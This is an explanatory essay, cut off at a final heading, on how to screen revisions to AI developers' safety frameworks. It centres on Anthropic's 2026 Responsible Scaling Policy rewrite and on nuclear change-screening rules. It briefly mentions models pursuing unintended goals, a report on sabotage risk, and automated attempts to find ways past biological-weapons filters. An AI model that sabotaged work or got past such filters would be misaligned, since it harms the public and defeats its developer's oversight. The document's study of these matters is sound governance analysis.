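# Whether offsetting improvements may excuse a weakened AI safety commitment

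## Safety frameworks, their revision, and the question of offsets

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states how it will judge and limit catastrophic risk from its most capable models. Developers revise their published frameworks, and a single revision often loosens some commitments while tightening or adding others. Anyone who checks a revision has to decide whether the improvements may offset the weakened commitments.

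Suppose a developer's framework requires it to run a filter on every model above a stated level of biological skill, so that the model cannot help anyone build a weapon. The developer then publishes a new version that drops this requirement and adds a new one, to publish a report every three months on the attempts at misuse it has detected. It describes the revision as an overall improvement because outsiders will learn far more about how people try to misuse its models. Should the revision pass?

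The reporting duty here is an offset, which is an improvement in one part of a framework offered to make up for a weakening in another. Netting means passing a revision because its improvements seem to outweigh its weakenings. Two people can agree on every fact about the filter and the reports and still disagree about whether a checker should allow netting at all.

### Hard and soft commitments

Twelve AI companies published safety frameworks after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. It notes that most risk management in the industry remains voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make parts of it law. The frameworks have different titles (Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework),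 but their contents overlap. A typical framework covers how the company looks for dangerous capabilities, which capability levels trigger extra precautions, what those precautions are, when the company would pause, and who decides.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The best reached 34%, and the median was 18%. Vague wording contributed to the low scores and makes it unclear how much the frameworks bind anyone. Most companies put phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" next to actions as serious as pausing development, so an outsider can neither predict what the company will do nor establish afterwards whether it kept its word. The low scores also mean that the frameworks could be much improved, which is a reason not to treat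 revision as suspect in itself.

Revisions are best checked one commitment at a time. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced how frameworks changed from one version to the next, and defines a commitment as a statement in which the developer commits itself to a practice at any strength from "must" to "may". Zhu ranks "must", "will" and plain statements of present practice as the strongest wording, followed by "intend to" and "aim to", then "may" and "consider", and finally "recommend".

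A hard commitment names a required act or limit, leaves the developer little discretion, and makes it possible to show clearly that the developer broke it. Anthropic's framework contained one, which the company removed in its 2026 revision: "In the security context, we will delete model weights." (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.) Zhu classes this sentence as a consequence, meaning an action the developer must take after a given evaluation result. Whether the developer deleted the weights is a factual question, though an outsider might need help to answer it.

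A soft commitment is a goal, an intention or a discretionary clause, and the developer can miss it without breaking its word. xAI's December 2025 framework has a clear example: "We plan to add additional thresholds tied to other benchmarks." The plan has no date and no specific benchmark, so xAI could have gone years without adding a threshold and the statement would still have been true.

Readers cannot tell which kind a commitment is from its verb alone. Anthropic's first framework committed the company to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its safety procedures fell behind its models. The 2024 version instead promised that if a model needed safeguards the company could not yet put in place, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Both commitments are on the top rung of Zhu's ladder, but the later one is much softer because it leaves the company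 to judge what is prompt and what is acceptable.

### Screening and evaluation

A check on revisions can have two stages. Screening is a quick test of only whether a change needs fuller review. Evaluation is that fuller review of how much the change matters. US nuclear plants separate the two stages when they change their equipment or procedures.

A flag at screening therefore means that a revision needs review. The developer may still adopt the hypothetical revision after it is flagged, but someone must first work out how losing the filter affects the risk and whether quarterly reports offset any of that effect. If the screener does not flag the revision, nobody examines these questions.

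This changes what is at stake in the dispute over offsets. An offset that counts at evaluation is one consideration among several in front of a reviewer. An offset that counts at screening can keep the revision from reaching a reviewer in the first place. So it is perfectly consistent to give the reporting duty some credit at evaluation and none at screening. It is also possible to give it no credit at either stage, or to judge the whole revision together from the start. The costs of error matter here too: a needless flag wastes some of a reviewer's time, while a missed one loses the review. (Enough needless flags, though, and reviewers will stop reading closely.)

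### Two rules for screening a revision

To state the rules exactly, for each commitment i in either version, let dᵢ be the change in how strongly it binds the developer. This change is negative if the revision weakens or deletes the commitment, positive if the revision strengthens or adds it, and zero if the substance is unchanged.

The item-by-item rule flags a revision if any single commitment is weaker than before:

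> flag if dᵢ < 0 for at least one i

The package rule flags a revision only if it is worse as a whole. It needs a positive weight wᵢ for each commitment, which expresses how much that commitment matters to safety:

> flag if Σ wᵢdᵢ < 0

Invented numbers can illustrate the opening example, with the strength of each commitment scored from 0 to 3. The filter requirement fell from 3 to 0, so d₁ = −3. The reporting duty is new and scores 2, so d₂ = +2. The item-by-item rule flags the revision because d₁ is below zero, regardless of d₂. Under the package rule, the result depends on the weights.

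| Invented weights (filter, reporting) | Weighted sum | Package rule | Item-by-item rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | −3 + 2 = −1 | flag | flag |
| 1 and 2 | −3 + 4 = +1 | no flag | flag |
| 3 and 1 | −9 + 2 = −7 | flag | flag |

The package rule flags this revision exactly when −3w₁ + 2w₂ is below zero, which happens when reporting carries less than one and a half times the weight of the filter. The text of the two versions does not fix that ratio. If a revision contains at least one weakening and at least one improvement, the rule will flag it under some positive weights and clear it under others. Unless the weights are fixed in advance, the rule does not settle whether a mixed revision is flagged, and whoever sets the weights afterwards decides the case.

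The item-by-item rule flags every revision that the package rule flags, plus mixed revisions in which the improvements outweigh the weakened commitments. If no commitment has weakened, every dᵢ is zero or more, so the weighted sum cannot be negative and neither rule flags the revision.

It also requires much less information. A screener needs to know only whether each change strengthens or weakens the commitment, whereas the package rule also requires the size of each change, measured on a scale that can compare a filter with a report. But classifying a change as stronger or weaker takes judgement too. Google DeepMind once defined a danger level for AI research by progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates", and later changed this to acceleration "from historical rates". Zhu codes the change as a weakening because it removed the number, while the company's announcement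 described its capability levels as "sharpened".

The screener must also judge where one commitment ends and the next begins. If a screener treats the filter and the quarterly report as parts of one commitment to control misuse, the gain in one can offset the loss in the other within a single dᵢ, which allows netting despite the item-by-item rule. Zhu's codebook would block this because it counts a commitment as weakened if it is strengthened in some respects and weakened in others. A working item-by-item rule would need a similar provision.

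The choice of rule would matter for half of the twelve revisions, by seven developers, that Zhu traced, at least under a crude weighting. Zhu counted the commitments that each revision weakened, strengthened or added, with deletions and moves to another document counted as weakenings. All twelve revisions weakened at least one commitment, so the item-by-item rule would have flagged every one. Eleven also contained improvements. If every change counts as one point up or down, the package rule would flag six revisions and clear the other six, one of them on an exact tie.

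Counting changes this way is not a sound way to judge safety, as one of the cleared revisions shows. In 2026 Meta changed its rule for models that reach its "high" risk threshold from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Zhu counts 11 changes on the weakening side in that revision, against 13 strengthened commitments and 57 new ones, so the revision passes by a wide margin whether or not the new release rule is acceptable. The counts are also limited because Zhu coded the changes with the help of language models, and no second human coded them independently. Still, only very large errors would change the finding that mixed revisions are the norm.

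### What the law requires of a revision

Two legal regimes now cover revisions to frameworks. California's SB 53, archived in AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies most fully to companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework, comply with it, and review it at least once a year. If they make a "material modification", they must publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days.

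SB 53 requires a company to comply with its framework as currently written, so a company that deletes its filter requirement no longer has a duty under the Act to run the filter. Stelling and colleagues report that the Act allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, but that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation.

SB 53's provisions on revision do not mention offsets. The developer in the example could write in its justification that the quarterly reports do more good than the filter did, and the Act neither rules out that argument nor gives it legal weight. As Zhu points out, the Act also leaves "material modification" undefined and applies the phrase to the framework as a whole. A developer might argue that changes that balance out are not material. That argument looks weak, since a framework with two large changes has still changed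 substantially, but the text does not expressly rule it out.

In the European Union, the relevant text is the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). In a statement accompanying Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting call the Code a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act and say they wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under its obligations. A company that signs must attach a changelog to every framework update, describing how and why the framework has changed. It must also give the AI Office, the EU body that receives these documents, unredacted access to the update within five business days of confirming it.

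The Code has no rule on offsets either, though two of its provisions are relevant. One requires companies to keep their frameworks "at least state-of-the-art". Like the package rule, this standard applies to the whole document, but the comparison is with the best current practice rather than the company's previous version, so a framework could get weaker and still meet it. According to the other, a recital (an introductory statement of principle), innovations deserve recognition and consideration for wider adoption if developers can demonstrate "equal or superior safety or security outcomes through alternative means" that are more efficient. This concerns new ways of reaching the same outcome, so quarterly reports would fit only if the developer could show that they protect people at least as well as the filter did. Even then, the recital does not provide a test for revisions.

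Neither regime requires a developer to list each commitment it has changed, and a screener needs such a list before applying either rule. Zhu compared eight revisions with the developers' own accounts of them. By a strict standard, a reader could not properly identify 64% of the material changes from these accounts. By a lenient standard, which accepts a mention of the general class of commitment, the figure was 30%. Under the strict standard, developers left 70% of weakenings unidentified, compared with 52% of strengthenings, though the difference almost vanishes under the lenient one. A screener who works from the company's summary will therefore miss many changes, and may well miss a larger share of the weakenings than of the strengthenings. It is safer to compare the old and new frameworks directly.

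No example has turned up of anyone currently running a screening test of this kind. Neither legal text sets one out. Zhu collected every retrievable version of the twelve developers' frameworks, along with their changelogs and announcements, and describes no developer or regulator that applies one. A company could have an unpublished internal test. The nearest public equivalents are Zhu's own coding of changes and a log of edits to AI companies' policies kept by The Midas Project, a nonprofit monitor. Both are the work of outsiders and record changes after the fact, so neither can trigger a review before a revision takes effect.

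## Anthropic's 2026 revision as a test case

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0, a complete rewrite. The company dropped several of its strongest commitments and added new ones on reporting and planning. Its main reason was that a developer that pauses alone may only let less careful rivals take the lead. Anthropic (2026) presented the new measures as a gain in transparency and accountability. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, describe them as compensation for the loosened commitments. The revision is therefore a real case like the example of the filter and the quarterly reports, but with several changes on each side instead of one.

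### What Anthropic loosened

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set capability thresholds, which were levels of ability at which a model would become more dangerous. Each threshold required a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). The CBRN-3 threshold covered models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and it required the ASL-3 safeguards. CBRN-4 covered models that could help states' weapons programmes. Two other thresholds concerned AI research. A model reached AI R&D-4 if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and AI R&D-5 if it could dramatically speed up AI progress.

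The best-known loss is the duty to pause. Anthropic described the whole policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards that kept risk acceptable. In one clause, it promised that if a model in training matched or exceeded one that needed ASL-3 security, and that security was not yet in place, "we will pause training" until it was in place and Anthropic had established that it was sufficient. This was a hard commitment because it specified what Anthropic would do, what would trigger it and when training could resume.

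The explicit clauses on pausing training, withdrawing a model and deleting its weights were also narrower than the general pledge. They all concerned ASL-3, which Anthropic had put in place by the time of the rewrite. For more dangerous models, the duty to pause followed only from the general pledge, under which the company would judge what risk was acceptable. Williams and Freund therefore say the old policy "implied" a pause.

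Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) keeps a duty to delay in two situations, both of which depend on competitors. In the first, Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that could automate or greatly accelerate top-level research, and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It must then delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. Outsiders would have even less information, so these commitments are soft even though the required action is definite.

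Version 3.0 also changed the policy on security against theft by governments. Version 2.2 required the ASL-4 Security Standard, meant to stop state-level attackers from stealing model weights, for any model that reached AI R&D-5. For CBRN-4, Anthropic said only that it expected to need the standard. In version 3.0, the equivalent standard, Level 4 on the research institute RAND's scale, appears only among industry-wide recommendations, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. The earlier AI R&D-5 requirement was worded as a firm commitment, though Anthropic had never set out in detail what ASL-4 security would contain.

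Anthropic had promised to write an "affirmative case" if a model reached the AI R&D-4 threshold. This document would have identified the most pressing risks from models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, and explained how the company had reduced those risks to acceptable levels. Version 3.0 drops both the threshold and the promise. Its only threshold for automated research is a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Williams and Freund say Anthropic had previously interpreted AI R&D-5 this way. A "strong argument" about the risks from models with unintended goals is now a recommendation to the industry. The lost commitment was hard, because Anthropic would have had to produce an identifiable document as soon as it declared the threshold crossed.

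In a policy update on 10 February 2026, Anthropic reported that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it could not show that the model was safely below it. Anthropic removed the threshold two weeks later, perhaps not long before a model would have triggered this rule. The timing does not establish a motive, and the company still did much of the work the threshold would have required, though that work was now voluntary. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised when it launched the previous model, and gave an unredacted version to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for outside review.

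Version 2.2 also committed Anthropic to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying any model that reached that threshold. Specifying safeguards in advance was hard, and much of the specification was still missing. The policy described ASL-3 at length but left ASL-4 for a future update. Version 3.0 no longer uses fixed tiers for future models. Anthropic found lists of controls "overly rigid" and now prefers to describe the kind of argument a developer should be able to make.

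Version 3.0 also weakens the policy in smaller ways that Williams and Freund do not list. Version 2.2 put the burden of proof on the company, as Opus 4.6 shows, whereas version 3.0 applies its automated-research threshold when Anthropic "determines" that a model has reached it. Version 2.2 also required new tests for dangerous capabilities after a fourfold rise in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms) or six months of accumulated improvements, and version 3.0 has no such number. Anthropic had also promised to prepare procedures for pausing training and to run exercises on them. Version 3.0 contains no equivalent, though the company may still do this internally.

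### The escape clause

The duty to pause had always come with an exception. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The 2024 version greatly widened the exception. If another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards. It would then also make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

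This clause was in a footnote, and many readers took the commitment to pause as binding. Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for failing to correct that impression. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the policy had always warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He accepts that it was easy to think otherwise. Williams and Freund report that he also calls the move away from an implied duty to pause the biggest change in version 3.0.

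The escape clause made the old commitment less binding, but Anthropic still had to pause by default unless it could point to another developer that was behaving worse. Under version 3.0, Anthropic may proceed by default unless evidence about its competitors obliges it to delay. Someone who takes the clause seriously should therefore record a smaller weakening, but dᵢ is still negative, so the dispute over how binding the old commitment was doesn't change the result under the item-by-item rule.

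### What stayed and what Anthropic added

Version 3.0 commits Anthropic to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections already in operation, including filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers (programs that block dangerous requests and answers), access controls, rewards for people who find ways round the filters, and security controls. Williams and Freund stress that the company did not lower any existing safeguard. That is true of the measures themselves, but the promise about their results is weaker. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to show that the measures worked against persistent attempts at misuse, and to restrict deployment if it could not. In version 3.0, it expects them to keep meeting a similar standard but offers no guarantee.

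The most substantial addition is the Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. In each report, it must assess the remaining risk from each type of threat, give an overall assessment, and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. The reports cover every publicly deployed model, as well as any model used only inside the company that Anthropic decides poses significant extra risk. Anyone can check whether Anthropic has met its duty to publish, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether to proceed, and no clause obliges them to stop if Anthropic reports that the risk is too high. If their case rests heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees meant to hold the company to its mission, must also approve the report.

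Some of this reporting would have happened anyway. Williams and Freund observe that its contents look broadly consistent with what companies are already expected to provide under SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, although to regulators rather than the public.

The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, with target dates. Anthropic says these are "not hard commitments". Its only firm promise is to report whether it meets them, though it also says it will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious merely because it could not achieve it.

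Anthropic must obtain external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model, defined by the threshold for automated research, and the public version omits so much that a reader could not judge the conclusions. Anthropic decides whether each condition holds. When both do, the requirements are quite demanding. The reviewer can have no financial interest in the company, sees an almost unredacted text, and may publish its disagreements. Otherwise, Anthropic promises only to "work toward" regular review.

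The last addition concerns competitors' safeguards. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguard is a significant improvement, it will make "a significant effort" to meet or exceed that standard, but it will not necessarily delay a model to do so. This is weaker than Williams and Freund's summary of it as a commitment to match a competitor's better safeguard where the cost is similar.

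| Change in version 3.0 | Effect | Hard or soft |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to pause | Loosened: delay now depends on competitors | Hard for ASL-3 and softer above it, with an escape clause |
| Security against state-level theft | Loosened: now a recommendation to the industry | Hard at AI R&D-5, soft at CBRN-4 |
| Affirmative case at AI R&D-4 | Dropped | Hard |
| Safeguards specified in advance | Loosened: no fixed tiers for future models | Hard promise, mostly unfilled |
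| Risk Reports | Added | Hard on publication, soft on what follows |
| Frontier Safety Roadmap | Added | Soft |
| External review | Added for narrow cases | Hard once triggered, but Anthropic judges the trigger |
| Matching competitors' safeguards | Added | Soft |

### What became of the additions

Anthropic has so far published its Risk Reports on schedule. The first came out in February 2026 with the new policy, and the second in August. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the August report described the company's models as of 15 July. If Anthropic kept to its own limit of 30 days between that date and publication, it published the report by 14 August, within the six months allowed.

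The February report also received outside criticism. In May 2026 METR published a review of the section in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. The policy did not require this review, since Anthropic had placed Opus 4.6 below even the old AI R&D-4 threshold. METR also updated the review to account for changes that Anthropic planned to make to the report. METR's updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still finds that the report does not adequately support its conclusion.

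This is good evidence that the reports can expose Anthropic's reasoning to serious challenge, but much weaker evidence that they limit what the company does, because a critical review does not oblige it to change anything about a model. Review also has not become routine. Mowshowitz reports that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an external review of the August report but had not done so.

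The Roadmap has a longer record. Anthropic logs and dates changes to its goals, and *Previous goals* preserves the wording of those the company has met, changed or withdrawn. As of 19 October 2026, the record for goals that had fallen due or ended early was as follows.

| Goal | Target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Anthropic had started two by 2 April |
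| Report on how long to keep customer data | 1 April 2026 | Met on 29 March, with no follow-up goal |
| First phase of a project on isolated networks | 15 May 2026 | Postponed to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Prototype to verify which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Met |
| Policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Anthropic declared it met on 8 July |
| Training and testing in line with Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly met, then retired |
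| Internal attacks on filters that match outside testers | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October 2026 |

The early success on filters is the clearest result. Anthropic built an automated system to find ways past its biological-weapons filters and compared it with the outside testers it pays for the same work. Across eight questions and three generations of filters, the system beat the best human submission in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the human contests had taken weeks or months. Anthropic ran and graded the comparison itself, but it had set the standard in February, and the result is specific enough for others to question.

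The goal concerning Claude's Constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, went less well. Anthropic kept the public text up to date and assessed its models against it, but tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it had intended. It also stopped routinely checking a sample of training data for conflicts with the Constitution because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed, which may be a sensible reason to drop them. Anthropic then retired the goal while it reconsidered which alignment goals would be useful. This left the Roadmap with no dated goal for alignment, one of the four areas it is supposed to cover.

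Anthropic postponed the project on isolated networks ten days before the first phase was due, saying that the staff could do more for safety on other security work. It later called the project broadly achieved but acknowledged that it had done little on the physical security mentioned in the goal. Some goals were almost impossible to miss. After the report on customer data, Anthropic had six weeks to publish a new goal or announce that it would not, and it chose the announcement. A goal added in October likewise requires the company to publish a proposal on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027 or explain by then why it decided against one.

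On the whole, Anthropic has done much of what it said it would and has been open about the rest. Three earlier goals were not yet due: broad security improvements, automated investigation of attacks, and monitoring of internal development. But Anthropic itself chose the goals, moved the dates and graded the results. Williams and Freund had warned about this dependence on self-reporting.

### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

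Anthropic revised the new policy four times in its first five months, and some revisions changed the additions. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, appears to be the latest.

Version 3.1, in April, rewrote the threshold for automated research and added a statement about pausing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) counts the threshold as crossed if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress is twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and automated research is a plausible cause. The company described the changes as clarifications. Version 3.2, later that month, was a clear improvement. It allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to require an external review and approve the reviewers, so the decision no longer depends only on the company's judgement of whether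 the two original conditions are met.

In May, version 3.3 changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Previously, a model crossed it by significantly helping a capable team make a weapon with the potential for damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Now the model must stand in for scarce, world-leading experts, which seems like a higher bar, but the potential damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19. Screeners could reasonably disagree about whether this change weakens or strengthens the commitment.

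Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is a small, mixed revision. It requires Anthropic to disclose each redaction in a public Risk Report, but it also cuts the number of employees who must receive the unredacted version from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200. The policy relies on those employees to object if the public version hides too much. The new version also lets a Risk Report describe the company as it stood up to 30 days before publication. The August report used this provision a few weeks later, and Mowshowitz thinks a month is now a long time to leave out.

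Version 3.4 also raises the automated-research threshold. Progress must now be twice as fast as both the rate expected without AI's help and the fastest sustained rate Anthropic observed before AI contributed significantly. Continued progress on the same trend must be "likely" to bring further acceleration, where version 3.1 said only that it "could". Anthropic explains that it does not want to count cases where AI's help merely offsets a slowdown from other causes. The explanation is coherent, but the same threshold defines a "highly capable" model, so raising it also narrows mandatory external review and the two remaining duties to delay. The item-by-item rule would clear version 3.2 and flag version 3.4.

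### A pause without a commitment to pause

In a post of 31 August 2026, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said that it had halted external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, in which models learn through trial and reward. No clause of version 3.4 plainly required these steps. In a statement added to the policy in April, however, Anthropic said that it "would strongly consider pausing" in situations its commitments do not cover.

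The episode is evidence that Anthropic might still pause training after dropping the commitment, but it provides little evidence about whether the commitment was worth having. Anthropic chose what to pause and for how long, and it paused only part of its training. Under the clause in version 2.2, the company had to meet a security standard before it could end a pause. Such a commitment matters most when pausing is expensive and the company would rather not do it, and one partial, voluntary pause does not test whether the company would pause under those conditions. It is also unclear whether version 2.2 would have required this pause, since its explicit trigger was a model that needed stronger security than was in place.

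For a screener the pause changes nothing in the ledger, since the company could decline to pause next time without breaking any commitment.

### The verdict of each rule

The item-by-item rule flags version 3.0 because that version dropped the affirmative case and moved state-level security into the recommendations. Either change is enough by itself, regardless of how seriously anyone took the escape clause or how good the Risk Reports turned out to be.

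Invented scores on the earlier scale from 0 to 3 can show how far the package rule's verdict moves. In this example, the affirmative case falls by 3, state-level security by 2 and specification in advance by 1. Risk Reports add 3, external review adds 2, and the Roadmap and the promise about competitors add 1 each. The duty to pause falls by 2 if the screener ignores the old escape clause, and by 1 if the screener discounts the duty because of it.

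| Invented weights | Escape clause ignored | Escape clause counted |
|---|---|---|
| Every change weighs 1 | −8 + 7 = −1, flag | −7 + 7 = 0, no flag |
| Duty to pause weighs 3, the rest 1 | −12 + 7 = −5, flag | −9 + 7 = −2, flag |
| Risk Reports weigh 2, the rest 1 | −8 + 10 = +2, no flag | −7 + 10 = +3, no flag |

If the weights are equal, whether anyone reviews the new policy depends on a footnote in the old one. Otherwise, the footnote is irrelevant, and the result depends on whether a duty to publish outweighs a duty to stop.

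People who weighed the actual revision also disagreed. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), found that almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models remained. Williams and Freund were rather negative at first but became more positive after studying the Roadmap and the Risk Reports. They still would not call the revision a net improvement outright, because that depended on how Anthropic carried it out and how other companies reacted. A screener applying the package rule on 24 February would have had to guess how both would turn out.

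## Judging each weakened commitment on its own, as nuclear screening does

A screener who judged each weakened commitment alone would not have had to make those guesses. US nuclear plants have screened their own changes in much this way for about 25 years, under section 50.59 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.59). The rule determines when a plant may change its equipment or procedures without first getting approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

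### The rule and its history

Every US nuclear plant keeps a safety analysis report, which describes its equipment and procedures and includes analyses showing that the plant can cope with accidents. Section 50.59 applies to proposed changes to anything the report describes. The plant's engineers first satisfy themselves that the change is safe, then apply 50.59 to find out whether it needs a licence amendment. *Guidelines for 10 CFR 50.59 Evaluations* (2000), from the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, calls the rule "a threshold for regulatory review" and distinguishes this from a final judgement of safety. A safe change can therefore still need approval.

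The industry wrote its first guide to the rule in 1989. NRC (1997) found the guide's evaluation process generally sound but could not endorse it, partly because its advice on increases in the probability or consequences of accidents did not match the rule's wording. By then, plants and the regulator had clearly been reading the rule differently. The Commission ordered a rewrite of the rule in 1998 and issued the new version in October 1999. It defined key terms and let plants make changes without prior approval if they caused only "minimal increases" in risk. Plants judge whether an increase is minimal during evaluation, not screening.

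NEI revised its guide to fit the new rule. The NRC endorsed the revised guide, NEI 96-07, Revision 1, in November 2000, and most plants use it, according to the NRC's inspection guidance. The industry wrote the screening test itself, after taking comments from the regulator. That makes it hard, in the dispute over offsets, to dismiss the test as one that a suspicious regulator imposed on companies that knew better.

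The rule may soon change again. NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) is a proposed rule that follows a presidential order to overhaul the agency's regulations. It would let plants use calculated estimates of overall accident risk to show that an increase is minimal. It would also let them change more of their analysis methods without approval, if the NRC had approved their programme for checking such methods. Both changes would relax the evaluation that follows a flag but would not change the screening test. The proposal was open for public comment until 31 August 2026, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). In June, NRC (2026) also endorsed an alternative to the 50.59 criteria for plants licensed under a newer, risk-based method.

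### What screens in

NEI (2016), a marked-up draft supplement on digital equipment, repeats the screening text of Revision 1 with some edits. A change "screens in" (needs an evaluation) if it adversely affects a design function (what the safety analysis relies on a piece of equipment to do), the way the plant performs or controls that function, or the analysis showing that the equipment will do its job. A change that has no effect on these, or only good effects, generally screens out.

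Under NEI's guidance, a change that does some good and some harm still screens in, and the evaluation then focuses on the adverse effects. The screener ignores how large an adverse effect is, because the evaluation measures that.

NEI looks only at adverse effects because only these can make a change meet the criteria for prior approval. A change needs approval if it meets any one of the eight criteria, so a benefit under one doesn't remove the need for approval under another. If screeners let benefits cancel harms, they would clear some changes that the evaluation would have sent to the regulator. If they instead flag every adverse effect they find, they can wrongly clear a change only when they fail to notice its adverse effects.

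This is the best argument for the item-by-item rule, and it doesn't depend on the eight criteria. Suppose the fuller review of a safety framework would weigh the revision as a whole. Finding out whether quarterly reports make up for a lost filter would require estimating how many dangerous requests the filter stops and how many the reports would lead someone else to stop. Making those estimates is the main work of an evaluation. A screener who weighs the reports against the filter has to guess at these numbers, and if the guess favours the developer, nobody goes on to estimate them.

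The screener still has to look beyond the part that the plant is changing. NEI gives the example of extra heat load on a heat exchanger that has no safety role itself, but whose cooling system also cools safety equipment. Changes to a framework can have similar indirect effects. When Anthropic raised its automated-research threshold in version 3.4, it narrowed both mandatory external review and its two remaining duties to delay, without editing the clauses on either. Additions to a plant or a framework also need checking. A new exception, for example, adds text to a framework but weakens the commitment it applies to.

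Plants run this screen themselves. They are expected to document the changes they screen out, and NRC inspection procedures also cover those changes, so a plant cannot count on a wrong decision staying hidden. A developer could likewise screen its own revisions, as long as outsiders could inspect the ones it cleared.

### The diesel generator

Emergency diesel generators supply a plant with power when its outside supply fails. In NEI's example, the diesel starts in 10 seconds, and the analysis of emergency core cooling relies on it starting within 12. A proposed relay change would delay the start.

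If the new start time is 12 seconds, the change screens out because the diesel, though slower than before, still does what the analysis requires. A change to 13 seconds screens in, even if the plant has already redone its safety analysis and shown that the core stays cool and radiation doses remain within their limits. The new analysis may well be right, and the plant can use it in the evaluation, but screening isn't meant to judge it.

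A hypothetical AI developer, analogous to the nuclear plant, promises to retest its models for dangerous capabilities at least every six months, and in practice retests them every four months.

| | Diesel generator | Invented developer |
|---|---|---|
| Relied on or promised | Start within 12 seconds | Retest at least every 6 months |
| Present performance | 10 seconds | Every 4 months |
| Screens out | Start slows to 12 seconds | Retesting slows to every 6 months |
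| Screens in | Start slows to 13 seconds | Promise changes to every 7 months |

The comparison shows that the item-by-item rule protects the developer's promise rather than its practice. The developer can use up the margin between the two without being flagged, even though its models then go two months longer without a test. But it is flagged if it loosens the promise itself, even if it has good evidence that seven months is often enough. Anyone who cares mainly about what developers do will find this a serious limitation. However, outsiders can compare two published documents, and they often cannot observe a company's practice at all.

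In nuclear screening, a plant can use engineering evidence to show that a change does no harm to a design function, in which case the change screens out, but not to show that a harm is acceptable. NEI gives the example of the dampers that seal off a plant's control room after an accident. If a new controller closes them faster, the calculated radiation dose to the operators falls. The plant must update its calculations, but the change screens out. If the new controller closes them more slowly and the calculated dose rises, the plant must check that the dose is still within its limit, and the change screens in.

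The analogy is weaker here because a developer's promised figure may not come from a safety analysis. The plant's cooling analysis depends on the 12-second figure, so there is a reason to treat 12 and 13 seconds differently, but a developer's six months may be a round number that someone chose years ago. Frameworks rarely include an analysis showing which commitments the company's safety depends on. Without one, a screener has to treat every commitment as if safety depended on it, and will flag some changes that don't matter.

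### When changes count as one

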